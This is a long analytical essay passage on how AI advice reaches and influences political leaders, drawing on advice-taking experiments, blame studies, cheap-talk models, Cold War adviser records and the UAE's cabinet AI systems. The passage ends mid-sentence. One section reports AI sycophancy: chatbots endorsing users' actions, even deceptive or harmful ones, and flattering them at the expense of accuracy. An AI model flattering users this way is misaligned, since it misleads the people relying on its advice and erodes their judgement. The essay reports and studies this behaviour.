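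Another experiment, with 889 Danish councillors in the same period, tested whether having to justify an answer reduces the bias. The councillors again had to pick the better of two suppliers, this time of elderly care. Some knew beforehand that they would have to write an argument suitable for somebody who disagreed with them.

| Group | Correct when the figures were most unwelcome | Correct when they were most welcome | Difference (points) |
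|---|---|---|---|
| Councillors, no justification | 57% | 92% | 35 |
| Councillors, justification required | 44% | 98% | 54 |
| Public, no justification | 32% | 83% | 51 |
| Public, justification required | 47% | 81% | 34 |

Having to justify themselves made politicians more biased. It may have made the public less biased, but that effect was only marginally significant. The difference between the two groups' responses was clear. In a companion experiment, the requirement made councillors study the information for longer, 29.3 seconds on average instead of 24.3, so laziness does not explain their mistakes. An experimenter who had tested only the public might have recommended requiring justification to reduce bias.

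The extra bias came entirely from councillors who had been in office for years. Councillors first elected the previous autumn did not show it. The most politically interested members of the public did not behave like politicians either, which suggests that people learn this response on the job. Experienced councillors also changed their arguments to fit the figures, citing them when they were favourable and more often raising other considerations, such as equity or staff training, when they were not. These comparisons were exploratory, but they may be relevant to cabinet ministers, who have usually spent longer in politics than a newly elected councillor.

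AI could remove one source of error here. Councillors went wrong partly because they failed to turn counts into rates, and a system that showed "84% against 77%" would leave little room for misreading. An experienced politician could still object, perhaps fairly, that parental satisfaction is the wrong measure.

### Following the machine when it agrees

None of the Danish figures came from an AI, but some experiments with algorithms have also found that people follow them selectively. In the Netherlands, researchers gave members of the public a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. The researchers found no automation bias. In a second experiment, though, people were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when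 the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The source of the prediction made no significant difference.

This selective adherence did not appear when 1,345 Dutch civil servants took the same kind of test. They took part soon after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results, and the researchers suspect the scandal had made officials more wary. If so, how selectively a government uses AI may depend on how recently it has been through such a scandal.

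*‘Just like I thought’* reports an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their own professional intuition, and explaining the recommendations made no difference. This selectivity offers some protection against a faulty system, but it also means that officers gain little from a good one.

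The average weight placed on advice can overstate an AI's influence when a minister follows the advice selectively. Suppose a minister fully adopts AI advice when it agrees with party policy, which happens 40% of the time, and ignores it otherwise. The AI never changes a decision, though it may make the minister much more confident about the ones it supports. Yet averaged across many decisions, it appears to have 40% of the influence it could have, close to the usual laboratory figure.

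### Power and the discounting of advice

Holding power may itself make people listen less. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in which 254 American adults estimated the value of the coins in three jars. Participants then spent two minutes writing about a time when they held power, a time when they lacked it, or their recent meals. They then saw another person's estimates, which were in fact the correct answers rounded to the nearest dollar, and could revise their own.

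The weight on advice was 0.19 among people who had recalled having power, 0.28 among those who had recalled lacking it and 0.26 among those who had described their meals. The first group was also more confident, which explained part of the effect, although its original estimates were no more accurate. In another experiment, 126 students guessed university tuition fees after receiving real advice of varying quality, and the weight was 0.19 in the powerful group and 0.25 in the other. The powerful group's final estimates were off by an average of $10,015, compared with $8,748 for the other group, but the difference was not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.086).

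See and colleagues also went outside the laboratory, surveying 208 people about to start a business degree, most of whom were still in full-time work, and asking their coworkers to rate how open they were to advice. Those who reported more power at work got slightly lower ratings (standardised effect −0.12). Coworkers tended to rate people they saw as more open to advice as better leaders, so being known for taking advice need not make someone look weak.

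*Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2012) reports much larger effects. In one experiment with coin jars and 132 students, those who recalled having power gave advice a weight of 0.14, while those who recalled lacking it gave it 0.63. Powerful participants ignored an experienced adviser on 75.5% of their judgements, compared with 9.4% for powerless participants. This seemed to be partly because powerful participants felt competitive with experts, and prompting them to feel cooperative made them more willing to listen.

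See and colleagues gave people almost the same task as Tost and colleagues but found a gap of 0.09 rather than 0.49. The participants and payments differed, but hardly enough to explain a fivefold difference. Harvard also revoked the tenure of Francesca Gino, one of Tost's co-authors, in May 2025 after an investigation into alleged research misconduct (GBH News, *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties*, 2025). Gino denies wrongdoing, and the Harvard case concerned other papers. Because readers could not otherwise tell which results depended on Gino, the Many Co-Authors project asked Gino's collaborators who had collected the data for 138 joint papers. The smaller estimates from See and colleagues are safer to use.

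Even those depend on a short writing exercise in which people recall a moment of power. Other researchers have questioned whether this reliably changes behaviour, and later experiments found that its effects shrank or reversed when people struggled to think of such a moment. A minister has real power every day and does not need the exercise, but has also had years to get used to that power. Powerful people may also pay closer attention than others to information that serves their goals, which would make a minister keener on useful advice.

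If the effect carries over at about the size See and colleagues found, it would cut the weight on advice by roughly a third, from 0.40 to about 0.27. The minister who began by putting the gain at 0.1 would then move to 0.21 instead of 0.26. This modest change would alter the decision only if switching cost between 21 and 26. The advisers in these experiments were all supposed to be human. A minister might see a machine as less of a rival than a distinguished economist, or might find it more galling to be corrected by a machine.

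### Shield or liability

The political risk of a decision depends partly on who would take the blame if it failed, and AI advice could raise or lower that risk. If "the system recommended it" works as an excuse, following AI advice becomes safer and overriding it riskier, so ministers will follow it more than laboratory participants do. If voters think a leader who follows a machine has failed to do the job, ministers will follow AI advice less, or will hide that they followed it. In the invented case where switching has a benefit of 30 and a downside of 40, an excuse worth 15 would be enough to make the minister switch.

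Some people may want AI advice to protect them from blame as much for their own comfort as for the public. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings warns that computer aids can weaken users' sense of moral responsibility for their actions, particularly in military settings. Cummings makes this argument about design and does not measure the effect.

Experiments on how people assign blame give some support to both predictions. In a laboratory study by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), people who delegated a task that ended in harm escaped punishment more easily if they had delegated it to a machine than to another person. This supports the shield prediction, though delegating a task goes further than taking advice on it. By contrast, Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2007) found that people thought less of doctors who used a computer aid to make a diagnosis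 than of doctors who made one unaided.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had either accepted or rejected an AI's advice and whose treatment had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants held doctors who accepted the advice less liable than doctors who rejected it. When the AI had recommended something unusual, rejecting it in favour of standard care gave no similar protection. An AI that recommends the conventional option may therefore strengthen an excuse the decision-maker already had.

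In the closest test for public officials, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) told representative samples of Americans about judges who agreed or disagreed with an algorithm's recommendation, and asked how much blame the judge deserved when things went wrong. On average, the algorithm had no significant effect on blame, whether the judge agreed with it or not, and it mattered no more than other sources of advice. Reactions did vary with people's trust in elites and whether they thought the judge was shirking responsibility.

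Unlike judges and doctors, who can cite professional standards in their defence, ministers face an opposition whose job is to argue that they were wrong whatever they did. After a failure, rivals can say that the minister handed the decision to a machine if the minister followed the AI's advice, or ignored a clear warning if the minister rejected it. The audience in the experiments also knew what the AI had recommended, while voters may never find out. The average effect on blame is therefore a weaker guide to a minister's choice than the worst headline each option could produce, so ministers will probably favour whichever option looks most ordinary.

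### Advisers that agree with the user

The AI described so far gave its advice regardless of what the person wanted to hear, but chatbots sometimes agree with or praise their users at the expense of accuracy. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering.

Myra Cheng and colleagues measured AI sycophancy in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). Eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, even when users described deceiving or harming someone. In experiments with 1,604 participants, advice from a sycophantic model on a personal conflict left people more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They still rated the sycophantic answers as better and trusted the model more.

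Advice about a quarrel with a friend is very different from advice about a budget, and newer models may flatter less. Still, the last result is a concern for any government that lets ministers choose their own AI, because they might prefer the one that agrees with them most. Officials can flatter ministers too, but they risk their careers and their standing with colleagues if the policy fails.

An adviser can be warm while telling someone they are wrong, so a pleasant manner should be distinguished from agreement. Su (2026), in *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice*, varies only the manner, comparing a supportive AI with a precise one at high and low risk. The experiment separates trust in an adviser's competence from trust based on feeling, which is useful for a private office choosing a system. The advice concerns everyday matters, protecting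 online accounts and wearing masks, so nobody's political position depends on the answer.

Leaders also have a freedom that participants in almost every advice experiment lack, which is to choose the question. "Which of these options is best?" and "What is the strongest case for my option?" will bring back different advice from the same model, and the second would do so even if the model never flattered anyone. A leader can also ask again. Suppose a balanced AI would support the leader's preferred policy 30% of the time, depending on the wording. With four independent attempts, the chance of at least one supportive answer is:

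1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76

A sycophantic model that gave support half the time would raise this to 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 0.94. Both figures are too high because one model's answers to similar questions are not independent, but they show how quickly repeated asking can produce a welcome answer, even from an honest adviser. If the leader stops at the first welcome answer and acts on it, the leader would appear to have followed the AI completely in a record of that last exchange.

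This form of selective adherence happens before there is a recommendation to accept or reject, so the usual experiment cannot detect it. Researchers could study it by letting participants write their own questions and recording every attempt. A private office could limit it by agreeing on the wording of the question before anyone sees an answer, then asking the same model for the best case against the minister's preferred option.

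## Advice that passes through officials and advisers

Most AI advice will probably reach ministers through officials, who ask the question, shorten the answer and put it into a paper under a human name. The minister may not know what the question was. Laboratory experiments leave these officials out. Their involvement can make AI less influential than the experiments suggest, because points get lost as the advice is passed up to the minister. It can also spread one model's mistake to several papers, which then seem to confirm each other.

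### Four routes to a leader

Take the grant programme again, for which an AI forecasts 500 applications. The forecast could reach the minister by at least four routes.

| Route | Who chooses the question | Who edits the answer | Does the leader know about the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An analyst uses AI for a costing | The analyst | The analyst, senior officials, finance staff, the private office | Probably not, unless a rule requires a note |
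| An official uses AI to summarise a long paper | The official, often with a general instruction to shorten it | The AI makes the cuts, and the official may check them | Only if the official mentions it |
| A political adviser asks AI for a view or an argument | The adviser, who knows what the leader wants | The adviser | Perhaps, by word of mouth |
| The leader asks on a personal phone | The leader | Nobody | Yes, but officials may not |

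The table sketches how paper moves through a government. How often each route carries AI advice is a separate matter.

When an analyst uses AI to prepare a costing, the minister sees only an official's work and so cannot defer to the machine or distrust it. The laboratory findings therefore apply to the analyst, who can do either. An official's name on the paper may also make the minister less careful, as Whyte's experiments suggested.

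Summaries carry a different risk because they can leave out important points. Suppose a forty-page paper spends one page on what happens if applications exceed the budget, and the AI drops that page. People further up won't see the point, so they can't consider it. The official also may not think of "shorten this" as a request for advice, because it sounds like a neutral instruction.

When AI advice comes through a political adviser, only one person handles it before it reaches the leader, and the leader trusts that person. The Downing Street aide who asked ChatGPT about Andy Burnham's speech was such an adviser, but the suggestions went no further. An adviser could just as easily ask for the best case for the leader's favourite option and present it as their own view.

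Of the ways AI advice can reach a leader, the leader's use of AI on their own phone is the most similar to the laboratory experiments. It is also the only one in which officials may not know what the leader has read, and so can't correct it.

### What three layers do to a warning

Officials have to leave things out when they brief a president. *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making* (Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, 2024) reports that by the mid-1960s American ambassadors were sending 400,000 words a day by telegraph, more than any president could have read.

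Suppose the AI warns that applications may overrun the budget. The warning has to get past the analyst's manager, the finance staff and the private office, and each has an 80% chance of keeping it:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

The minister sees the warning about 51% of the time. If ministers, like experimental participants, move 40% of the way towards advice they see, they move about 20% of the way on average across all such warnings (0.512 × 0.4), about half the laboratory figure.

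The calculation assumes that each layer decides independently. If all three cut material for the same reason, such as a two-page limit, a point that survives the first layer will usually survive the others, so a point's overall chance of getting through stays close to 80%.

Numbers can lose influence faster than warnings as they pass up the chain, because officials blend them with their own estimates. Suppose the analyst, a senior official and the minister would each have guessed 400 applications, and each moves 40% of the way towards the figure they receive. If the AI's estimate is 500, the analyst settles on 440, the senior official on 416 and the minister on about 406. The minister has moved only about 6% of the way towards the AI's figure, although each person took advice at the normal laboratory rate. This is the extreme case, since a minister with no prior estimate would probably just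 accept the 416.

### Why officials say less than they know

Officials may leave things out for lack of space, but also because they want something slightly different from the minister. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that this difference alone is enough to make advice vague. In its model, an adviser knows a fact that the decision-maker does not, and can say anything without penalty. The decision-maker knows which way the adviser leans. *Cheap Talk* (Wolitzky, 2024), a set of MIT lecture notes, gives a version simple enough to solve by hand.

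Suppose the true need for a grant programme is equally likely to be any amount between £0 and £100 million. The minister wants to fund the need exactly, while the official always wants £10 million more. If the minister believed precise figures, the official would add £10 million to each one. The minister would expect this, so precise figures cannot be credible.

A rough statement can be. Suppose the official says only whether the need is "low" or "high", with the dividing line at £x million. The minister then funds the middle of whichever range the official names, x/2 or (x + 100)/2. An official whose true figure is exactly x wants x + 10, and has no reason to shade the answer only if the two outcomes are equally far from that:

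(x + 10) − x/2 = (x + 100)/2 − (x + 10)

This gives x = 30. The official truthfully reports whether the need is below or above £30 million, and the minister spends £15 million if it is below and £65 million if it is above. If the true need is £35 million, the official wants £45 million, which is closer to £65 million than to £15 million, so the official prefers to report "high", which is true.

The official can credibly give more detail when the two sides' aims are closer. If the official wants only £5 million extra, they can credibly send three different messages, divided at about £13 million and £47 million. If the official wants £25 million extra or more, nothing they say is informative.

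Better AI does not help much here, because the minister hears "high" whether the AI tells the official that the need is £35 million or £95 million. The minister's spending misses the true need by £14.5 million on average. If the official made the decision, spending would miss by £10 million every time, which is one reason a minister might sensibly delegate it.

In this version of the model, the official and the person being advised would both do better if the advice were more informative, but the official cannot credibly promise to be precise.

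An AI forecast could change what a minister learns from officials if the minister can inspect it. Suppose an official who wants more money can withhold the forecast but not alter it. The official would gladly show a high figure, so withholding the forecast suggests that the figure is low. The minister can draw this inference only if they know the forecast exists, which they won't if officials use AI without telling anyone.

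Comparisons can also be more credible than praise. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller who wants to sell either of two goods can believably say which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. A minister might likewise learn more by asking which of two programmes is stronger than by asking whether one is good. Wolitzky doubts that this kind of result is robust, because even a slight preference for one of the goods could determine which one the seller calls better.

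Real officials also have reputations to protect, and a minister can check some claims later. The model is best read as an explanation of why advice becomes less precise, and the £30 million line as an illustration.

### What advisers told American presidents

Cold War archives show how much the people around a leader can matter. Jost and colleagues collected records of 2,685 meetings between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. They estimated the hawkishness of each of the 1,134 speakers, roughly their readiness to favour force, from facts such as party, birth decade and military service. They calibrated these estimates on surveys of foreign policy elites with similar backgrounds.

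In a sample of 258 meetings, about one in three of the presidents' contributions asked someone else for information or a view, and participants disagreed with one another in 64% of the meetings. The advice presidents heard depended on whom they asked. An adviser at the 80th percentile of hawkishness was 72% more likely than one at the 20th to recommend coercion or conflict. Hawks focused on threats and military violence, while doves focused on diplomacy and the adversary's point of view.

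Decisions followed the same pattern. The researchers counted 950 decisions about adversaries, of which 702 were conflictual, meaning anything from threats to the use of force. They weighted each adviser's hawkishness by how much that person spoke. The expected number of conflictual decisions more than tripled between the most dovish mix of advisers and the most hawkish. The president's own hawkishness had no systematic effect, though eight presidents are too few to settle that question.

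These advisers were not assigned to meetings at random, so a president already inclined to use force might have invited hawks. But the result held when Jost and colleagues compared meetings within the same administration and controlled for the topic. It also held when they ignored the meetings and looked only at who held the top security posts each month. Selection is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result. However, the tripling compares the two extremes, and an ordinary change in who attends would have a much smaller effect.

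If a hawkish adviser and a dovish one received the same AI assessment of a rival's troop movements, they would probably brief the president differently. An experiment in which every participant reads the same screen cannot detect this difference.

Departments shape advice as well. In *Informing the Leader*, Schub (2022) examined 61 occasions between the Eisenhower and Carter administrations when presidents considered using force. State Department officials were about 60% more likely than others to concentrate on an adversary's politics rather than its military. When officials were compared within the same crisis, the gap was no longer statistically significant on this yes-or-no measure, but it held on a finer scale. Words expressing uncertainty made up 5.6% of what State Department officials said, compared with 5.0% for other officials. Foreign politics is harder to observe than foreign military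 forces. Before the 1965 American intervention in the Dominican Republic, for example, defence officials were certain that two divisions or fewer could stabilise the island, while a State Department official warned that the loyalties of troops outside the capital were unclear.

The evidence was weaker for the old idea that officials' positions depend on their department. Pentagon civilians took the more aggressive position in 30% of the crises and State Department officials did in 25%, with no substantive difference in the rest. An official's department seems to affect which facts reach the leader and how confidently they are presented, while the recommendation depends more on the individual official.

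Leaders can challenge the advice they receive if they know enough. Saunders (2017), in *No Substitute for Experience*, compares the Iraq wars of 1991 and 2003, when many of the same seasoned advisers served George H. W. Bush and then his son, George W. Bush. The elder Bush had run the CIA and been ambassador to the United Nations, while his son had almost no foreign policy experience. Saunders argues that an experienced leader notices gaps in a plan, and that advisers prepare better when they expect the leader to notice. In March 2003 the younger Bush asked General Tommy Franks about plans for after the invasion. Franks said there would be "lord mayors" in the major cities and towns, and there was little follow-up.

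Saunders also expects advisers to give inexperienced leaders proposals that look precise, and AI makes such proposals easy to produce. A newcomer might be impressed by a forecast of "512 applications", while a minister who has run grant programmes might ask how last year's forecast turned out.

Two wars are weak evidence, especially because the attacks of September 2001 came between them. Jost and colleagues also found that hawkish advisers swayed experienced presidents about as much as inexperienced ones. The two findings may be compatible, since knowing which questions to ask could improve a plan without changing how much hawkish or dovish advisers influence the decision.

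*Leaders, Bureaucracy, and Miscalculation in International Crisis*, which uses data on institutions around the world from 1946 to 2015, finds that states tend to do better in crises when bureaucrats take part in the leader's decisions. This is a reason not to cut officials out, but some leaders do. Jost (2024), in *Bureaucracies at War*, argues that the institutions that supply the best information also give the bureaucracy power to punish the leader, so a leader may accept worse information in return for political safety. A private chatbot has no department behind it, so a leader might see it as a way to get good information without that political risk, but it also lacks an embassy and staff who have met the other side.

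### Five advisers and one model

Leaders often guard against bad advice by asking several people. Suppose five advisers each answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least three are right is:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

If five advisers all repeat the answer of one model that is right 80% of the time, their majority is right only 80% of the time. The same is true if just three repeat it, because three are a majority.

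| Advisers repeating the same model | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| None | 94% |
| Two | 90% |
| Three, four or five | 80% |

Three advisers are already a majority, so once they share a source it no longer matters what the other two think.

Agreement among advisers also becomes misleading. Five independent advisers who are each wrong one time in five would all be wrong about three times in 10,000, so a leader could safely treat their unanimous view as close to certain. If all five repeat the model's answer, they always agree and are still wrong one time in five. A leader who does not know where their answers came from cannot tell the two situations apart.

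If five independent advisers are each right 80% of the time, their majority view will be right about 94% of the time. That figure is a ceiling, since human advisers are never fully independent. They read the same cables and often went to the same universities. Five advisers who all repeated a model that was right 95% of the time would do slightly better, but whenever the model was wrong, all five would be wrong and none would object.

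It would be unwise to assume that group discussion will remove automation bias. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) reports three large group experiments on biases that can make conflict more likely, such as disliking a proposal because an adversary made it. Groups were as biased as individuals. Having a leader made no significant difference, and diverse groups did no better than similar-minded ones. The experiments did not involve AI advice, so they cannot show that a cabinet would share its members' automation bias.

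Saunders describes a related tendency, group polarisation, in which a group ends up more extreme than its members were on average. One cause is a limited pool of arguments, most of them favouring the same side. An AI could widen the pool if somebody asked it for objections. But if all the members had prepared with the same model and similar questions, the pool would be narrower than it looked.

For *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) gathered technology and regional experts to work through an imagined Chinese blockade of Taiwan. The experts were offered a hypothetical AI assistant that proposed military options and explained the likely consequences. Before trusting it, they wanted to know how it worked and to weigh its proposals against the views of the other people at the table, rather than simply accept or reject its advice.

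That took time, and Chivvis and Kavanagh conclude that AI could slow a crisis decision even though it speeds up analysis. A forged video, like the one in their scenario of Taiwan's president being arrested, could slow it further and inflame the public before anyone disproved it. Deciding more slowly might lose the initiative or leave time to question assumptions. But the experts also thought people could defer to a system with a formidable reputation, and one compared its presence to having Henry Kissinger at the table.

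The exercise was a workshop with no comparison group, and experts invited to think about AI are likely to ask more questions about it than tired ministers would. It adds to the laboratory findings by suggesting hypotheses to test. One is that a group's first response to an AI recommendation is to question it, which could make automation bias rarer in a cabinet than among people working alone at screens.

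Chivvis and Kavanagh expect the agency that builds and owns the AI to gain influence, and the best-funded agencies to build the strongest systems. If the Department of Defense had the strongest system, they think defence considerations would carry more weight in a crisis. Schub's evidence suggests that a defence ministry's system might provide far more information about an adversary's missiles than about its domestic politics, and be overconfident when it discussed the politics, though it would not necessarily recommend force more often.

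### A department's AI against the leader's own

A minister who uses a departmental system and a chatbot on their phone has two machine advisers. Liu and Sinchaisri tested a similar situation with the 69 students who acted as city managers. When participants saw advice labelled as coming from the city's system and from a personal AI assistant, they gave a weight of 0.37 to the city's system, 0.28 to the personal assistant and 0.35 to their own first forecast in making their final forecasts. The personal assistant's advice did not crowd out the city system's.

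They differed much more in whether they saw the personal assistant's advice at all. In the ten rounds where they had to type a code to see it, 20 of the 69 never saw it and three saw it every time.

Officials face a problem when they don't know whether a minister will also consult a chatbot, which Liu and Sinchaisri analyse with a mathematical model. Suppose the right forecast is 500, and the department expects the minister's chatbot to give 560. The department could report 440, so that a minister who averages the two gets 500. But a minister who never asked the chatbot would have only the department's figure, which is 60 too low.

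In the model, the department can steer the decision exactly if it knows that the minister always consults the chatbot, or never does. It does worst when the chance of consultation is:

1 − 1/(t + 2)

Here t is the chatbot's weight divided by the combined weight of the other two inputs. With the experimental weights, t = 0.28/(0.37 + 0.35) ≈ 0.39, so the worst case occurs when the minister consults the chatbot about 58% of the time. Even with the best possible recommendation, the decision then typically misses the right answer by about 16% of the gap between that answer and the chatbot's, or about 10 applications in this example.

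The researchers also tried a cruder counteraction on their participants. They shifted the city's figure by exactly the size of the personal assistant's error, in the opposite direction. The average final error was 24.9 with this adjustment and 30.3 without it. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 15.4 better to 4.5 worse, so the adjustment may have had no effect.

No department should want to work this way. The figures would be deliberately false, and the model assumes that the recipient does not suspect it. A minister who found out would start discounting every number from the department, which would bring back the vague communication described in Crawford and Sobel's model. It would be easier for the minister to tell officials what the chatbot said, so that they could respond openly and the uncertainty that causes the problem would disappear.

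### When layers catch mistakes and when they spread them

Losing half of an AI's points on the way to the minister is not always bad, because some of them are wrong. In one experiment on following wrong advice, participants adopted an AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. That is poor judgement for one person, but if several officials each filtered advice at these rates, wrong suggestions would make up a smaller share of what remained after each step.

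Suppose an AI makes 100 points, 75 of them right, and three layers of officials each judge every point afresh at those rates, passing on 77% of the right points and 61% of the wrong ones. About 34 right points (75 × 0.77³) and 6 wrong ones (25 × 0.61³) reach the minister, who therefore hears only 40 of the AI's 100 points, but 86% of them are right, up from 75%. The gains from good advice and the harm from bad advice are both smaller than in the laboratory, and the harm shrinks proportionally more.

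Now suppose the officials in the two later layers assume the analyst has already checked, and pass everything on. About 58 right points and 15 wrong ones get through, so only 79% are right. The paper still carries all three sets of initials, so the minister has the same reason to trust it as before. This seems the more likely arrangement when a deadline is close and the analyst has removed any mention of AI.

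Persuasive errors are a particular danger because officials may pass them on to the minister. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, inaccurate claims seemed to persuade about as well as accurate ones. If officials are no better than the participants at telling them apart, extra layers of review will remove accurate and inaccurate claims in equal proportion, and the minister will get a shorter paper that is no more accurate.

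An error can also spread across several offices, whereas in a laboratory it ends with the one person who follows the bad advice. Suppose the forecast of 500 applications is badly wrong. The finance ministry uses it to set the budget, another team uses it to decide how many staff to hire, and the press office uses it in a draft announcement. The minister then sees the same number in papers from three offices and may conclude that 500 must be right because everybody seems to agree on it. The minister may never have seen the AI's answer.

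A leader can also pass a mistake from their own phone down to officials. If the prime minister remarks in a meeting that there will be 500 applications, officials may build their papers around the figure without asking where it came from. Filtering doesn't catch the mistake, because the people who would normally check the number are taking it from their boss. Noting the source beside each figure would help in both cases, since anyone could then see that the three papers, or the prime minister's remark, relied on a single forecast.

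## Secrecy and the public record of leaders using AI

Noting where a figure came from helps only the people allowed to read the paper. For a planned raid or a bank at risk of failing, that may be a dozen people, and historians may wait decades for access. Secrecy affects how well a leader can use AI advice, and it is the main reason outsiders know so little about whether leaders use it.

### What secrecy does to the decision

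Participants in a typical advice experiment have no secret information that the AI lacks, unlike a leader who has read an intelligence report. If the chatbot runs on a company's servers, the leader has to leave the report out of the prompt, so the answer won't take it into account.

Suppose public information suggests a 70% chance that a hostile government will back down. The leader has also seen an intercepted message, of a kind four times as likely if that government means to fight as if it means to back down. The chance that it will back down is then:

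(0.7 × 1) / (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 4) ≈ 0.37

The leader should put the chance at 37%, but the chatbot's estimate is 70%. If the leader moves 40% of the way towards the chatbot's estimate, as people in experiments typically do, the leader's estimate rises to 50%. Any such movement is a mistake, because the leader has already used all the information the chatbot has. Averaging makes sense when each estimate draws on information the other lacks. Even if leaders weighted advice exactly as people do in experiments, doing so here would make their estimate worse.

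The order of the steps matters. A leader who had not yet formed a view could ask the chatbot about the public facts, start from its 70%, and then adjust for the intercept to reach 37% again. A government can also run a model on its own secure network, as armed forces do with systems such as Maven. But governments also restrict intelligence internally, so a system open to the whole cabinet may still lack information that only three cabinet members have.

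A leader's question to a chatbot can itself reveal a secret. Anyone who finds a question in the chatbot's logs about how people would react to a raid will guess that somebody is considering one. Bryson (2026), in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, a set of answers to a Korean journalist, warns that using AI in national security raises problems of cybersecurity and espionage. For difficult academic questions, Bryson tries several independent models, preferably from different countries. That would be sensible for a budget forecast, but for a raid, every extra model is another place from which the question could leak.

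Secrecy also means that fewer people see the answer. If each reader independently has a 10% chance of noticing an error, at least one of 20 readers will catch it 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰), but at least one of three readers only 27% (1 − 0.9³). The three may be better qualified than the 20, but they are probably busier. Checking an AI's answer takes some work because, as Bryson points out, the source a chatbot cites may not be the one its answer came from. A reader with the right clearance and enough time can still look up the source and see whether it supports the claim.

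People also need feedback to learn that an adviser is unreliable. Suppose an AI answers 20 questions for a minister in a year and is right 60% of the time, but the minister learns how only two of them turned out. There is a 36% chance that both answers were right, in which case the minister could easily conclude that the system is excellent. If the minister learned ten outcomes, the chance that all ten answers were right would be 0.6%.

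Secrecy can also improve the quality of advice. A minister who can consult an AI privately can ask basic questions without looking ignorant, and can drop a favourite idea before anyone knows about it. In the switching rule from the section on political incentives, privacy reduces the political damage from changing course. Whether that gain outweighs the loss of checking and feedback remains an open question, because all of these effects are inferred from how advice works rather than measured in experiments that varied secrecy.

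### What secrecy does to the evidence

Chatbots often keep logs of conversations, but governments have little reason to publish these logs. Researchers therefore depend on what leaders announce, what insiders leak and what is disclosed by accident.

Accidental disclosures make up a surprising share of the public record. In *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*, Han (2026) reports that a summary attached to a US defence bill amendment contained text generated by Anthropic's Claude, and that the amendment's sponsor, Representative Anna Paulina Luna, defended the staff who had used it. Nobody outside the office would have known if someone had deleted the stray text.

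It is impossible to estimate from press reports how often AI use goes wrong, because embarrassing cases are more likely to reach the press. Suppose leaders' offices consult AI 1,000 times and 50 of those occasions are embarrassing. If the press finds out about one in ten of the embarrassing cases and one in a thousand of the others, it will report about five embarrassing cases and one ordinary one. Over 80% of the published cases would be embarrassing, compared with 5% of all cases. Official announcements have the opposite bias, and usually come before there are any results.

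Even a complete log would lack a comparison, because a leader makes each decision once and nobody can observe what the same leader would have done without the AI. That matters because press coverage often runs together four different claims:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The leader has access to an AI | An announcement, a contract or an account |
| The leader uses it | Logs, published questions or a credible witness |
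| It influences the leader | The leader's view beforehand, and some idea of what would have happened without the AI |
| The leader decides better | All of that, plus how the decision turned out and how the alternative would have |

True claims about leaders' use of AI can cite numbers much larger than its net benefit. For example, an AI might be available for 100 cabinet decisions. Ministers might consult it on 30 and change six as a result, four for the better and two for the worse. The government could truthfully announce that AI supports all 100 decisions, and a critic could truthfully complain that ministers consulted it on 30, but the net benefit would be two better decisions.

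### The United Arab Emirates

No other government has publicly gone as far as the United Arab Emirates. In June 2025 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026. It would also join the Ministerial Development Council and the boards of all federal bodies and government companies, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member*. The system would analyse these bodies' decisions immediately and give technical advice, but the word "advisory" implies that it would have no vote.

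On 2 September 2026 the cabinet approved a second system, the Cabinet AI Advisor. According to the official description in Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, thirty-two specialised AI advisers assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each item before the cabinet, compare it with practice abroad and with national priorities, and make recommendations. They also follow up on decisions and their implementation around the clock. They use an approved set of inputs and sources, under rules meant to protect confidentiality.

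This design would deal with some of the problems of secrecy. A system built for the cabinet can receive papers that a minister could not paste into a public chatbot, and an approved list of sources should keep out some of the worst material. But whoever approves the list gains influence over what ministers hear and may leave out critics. The announcement also does not identify the models behind the 32 advisers. If they all run on one model, their agreement could be as misleading as that of five human advisers who consulted the same chatbot.

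At the same meeting, the cabinet approved another system, supported by AI, for issuing cabinet decisions quickly and without interruption. The published description is too brief to tell whether the system prepares the paperwork, shapes the decisions themselves, or does something in between.

The government does not appear to have published an evaluation of either advisory system, the share of recommendations that ministers accept, or any decision that a recommendation changed. *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (Al Amir, 2026) reports a more efficient government with faster and more accurate decisions as an aim rather than a result. The September announcement gives many figures on other subjects, including 308 million digital transactions, 92% customer satisfaction with priority services and 341,000 tagged trees, but nothing about what the National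 AI System had done since January.

The public record therefore supports the claim that leaders have access to AI advice. They probably use it, because a government that installs a system in its cabinet presumably runs it, but there are no published figures for how often ministers read its recommendations. There is no public evidence that the advice influences decisions or improves them.

An acceptance rate would be less informative than it sounds. Suppose the cabinet approves 90% of the proposals it considers and the AI recommends approving 90% of them. If ministers never read the recommendations, and the two sets of judgements are unrelated, they will still agree on:

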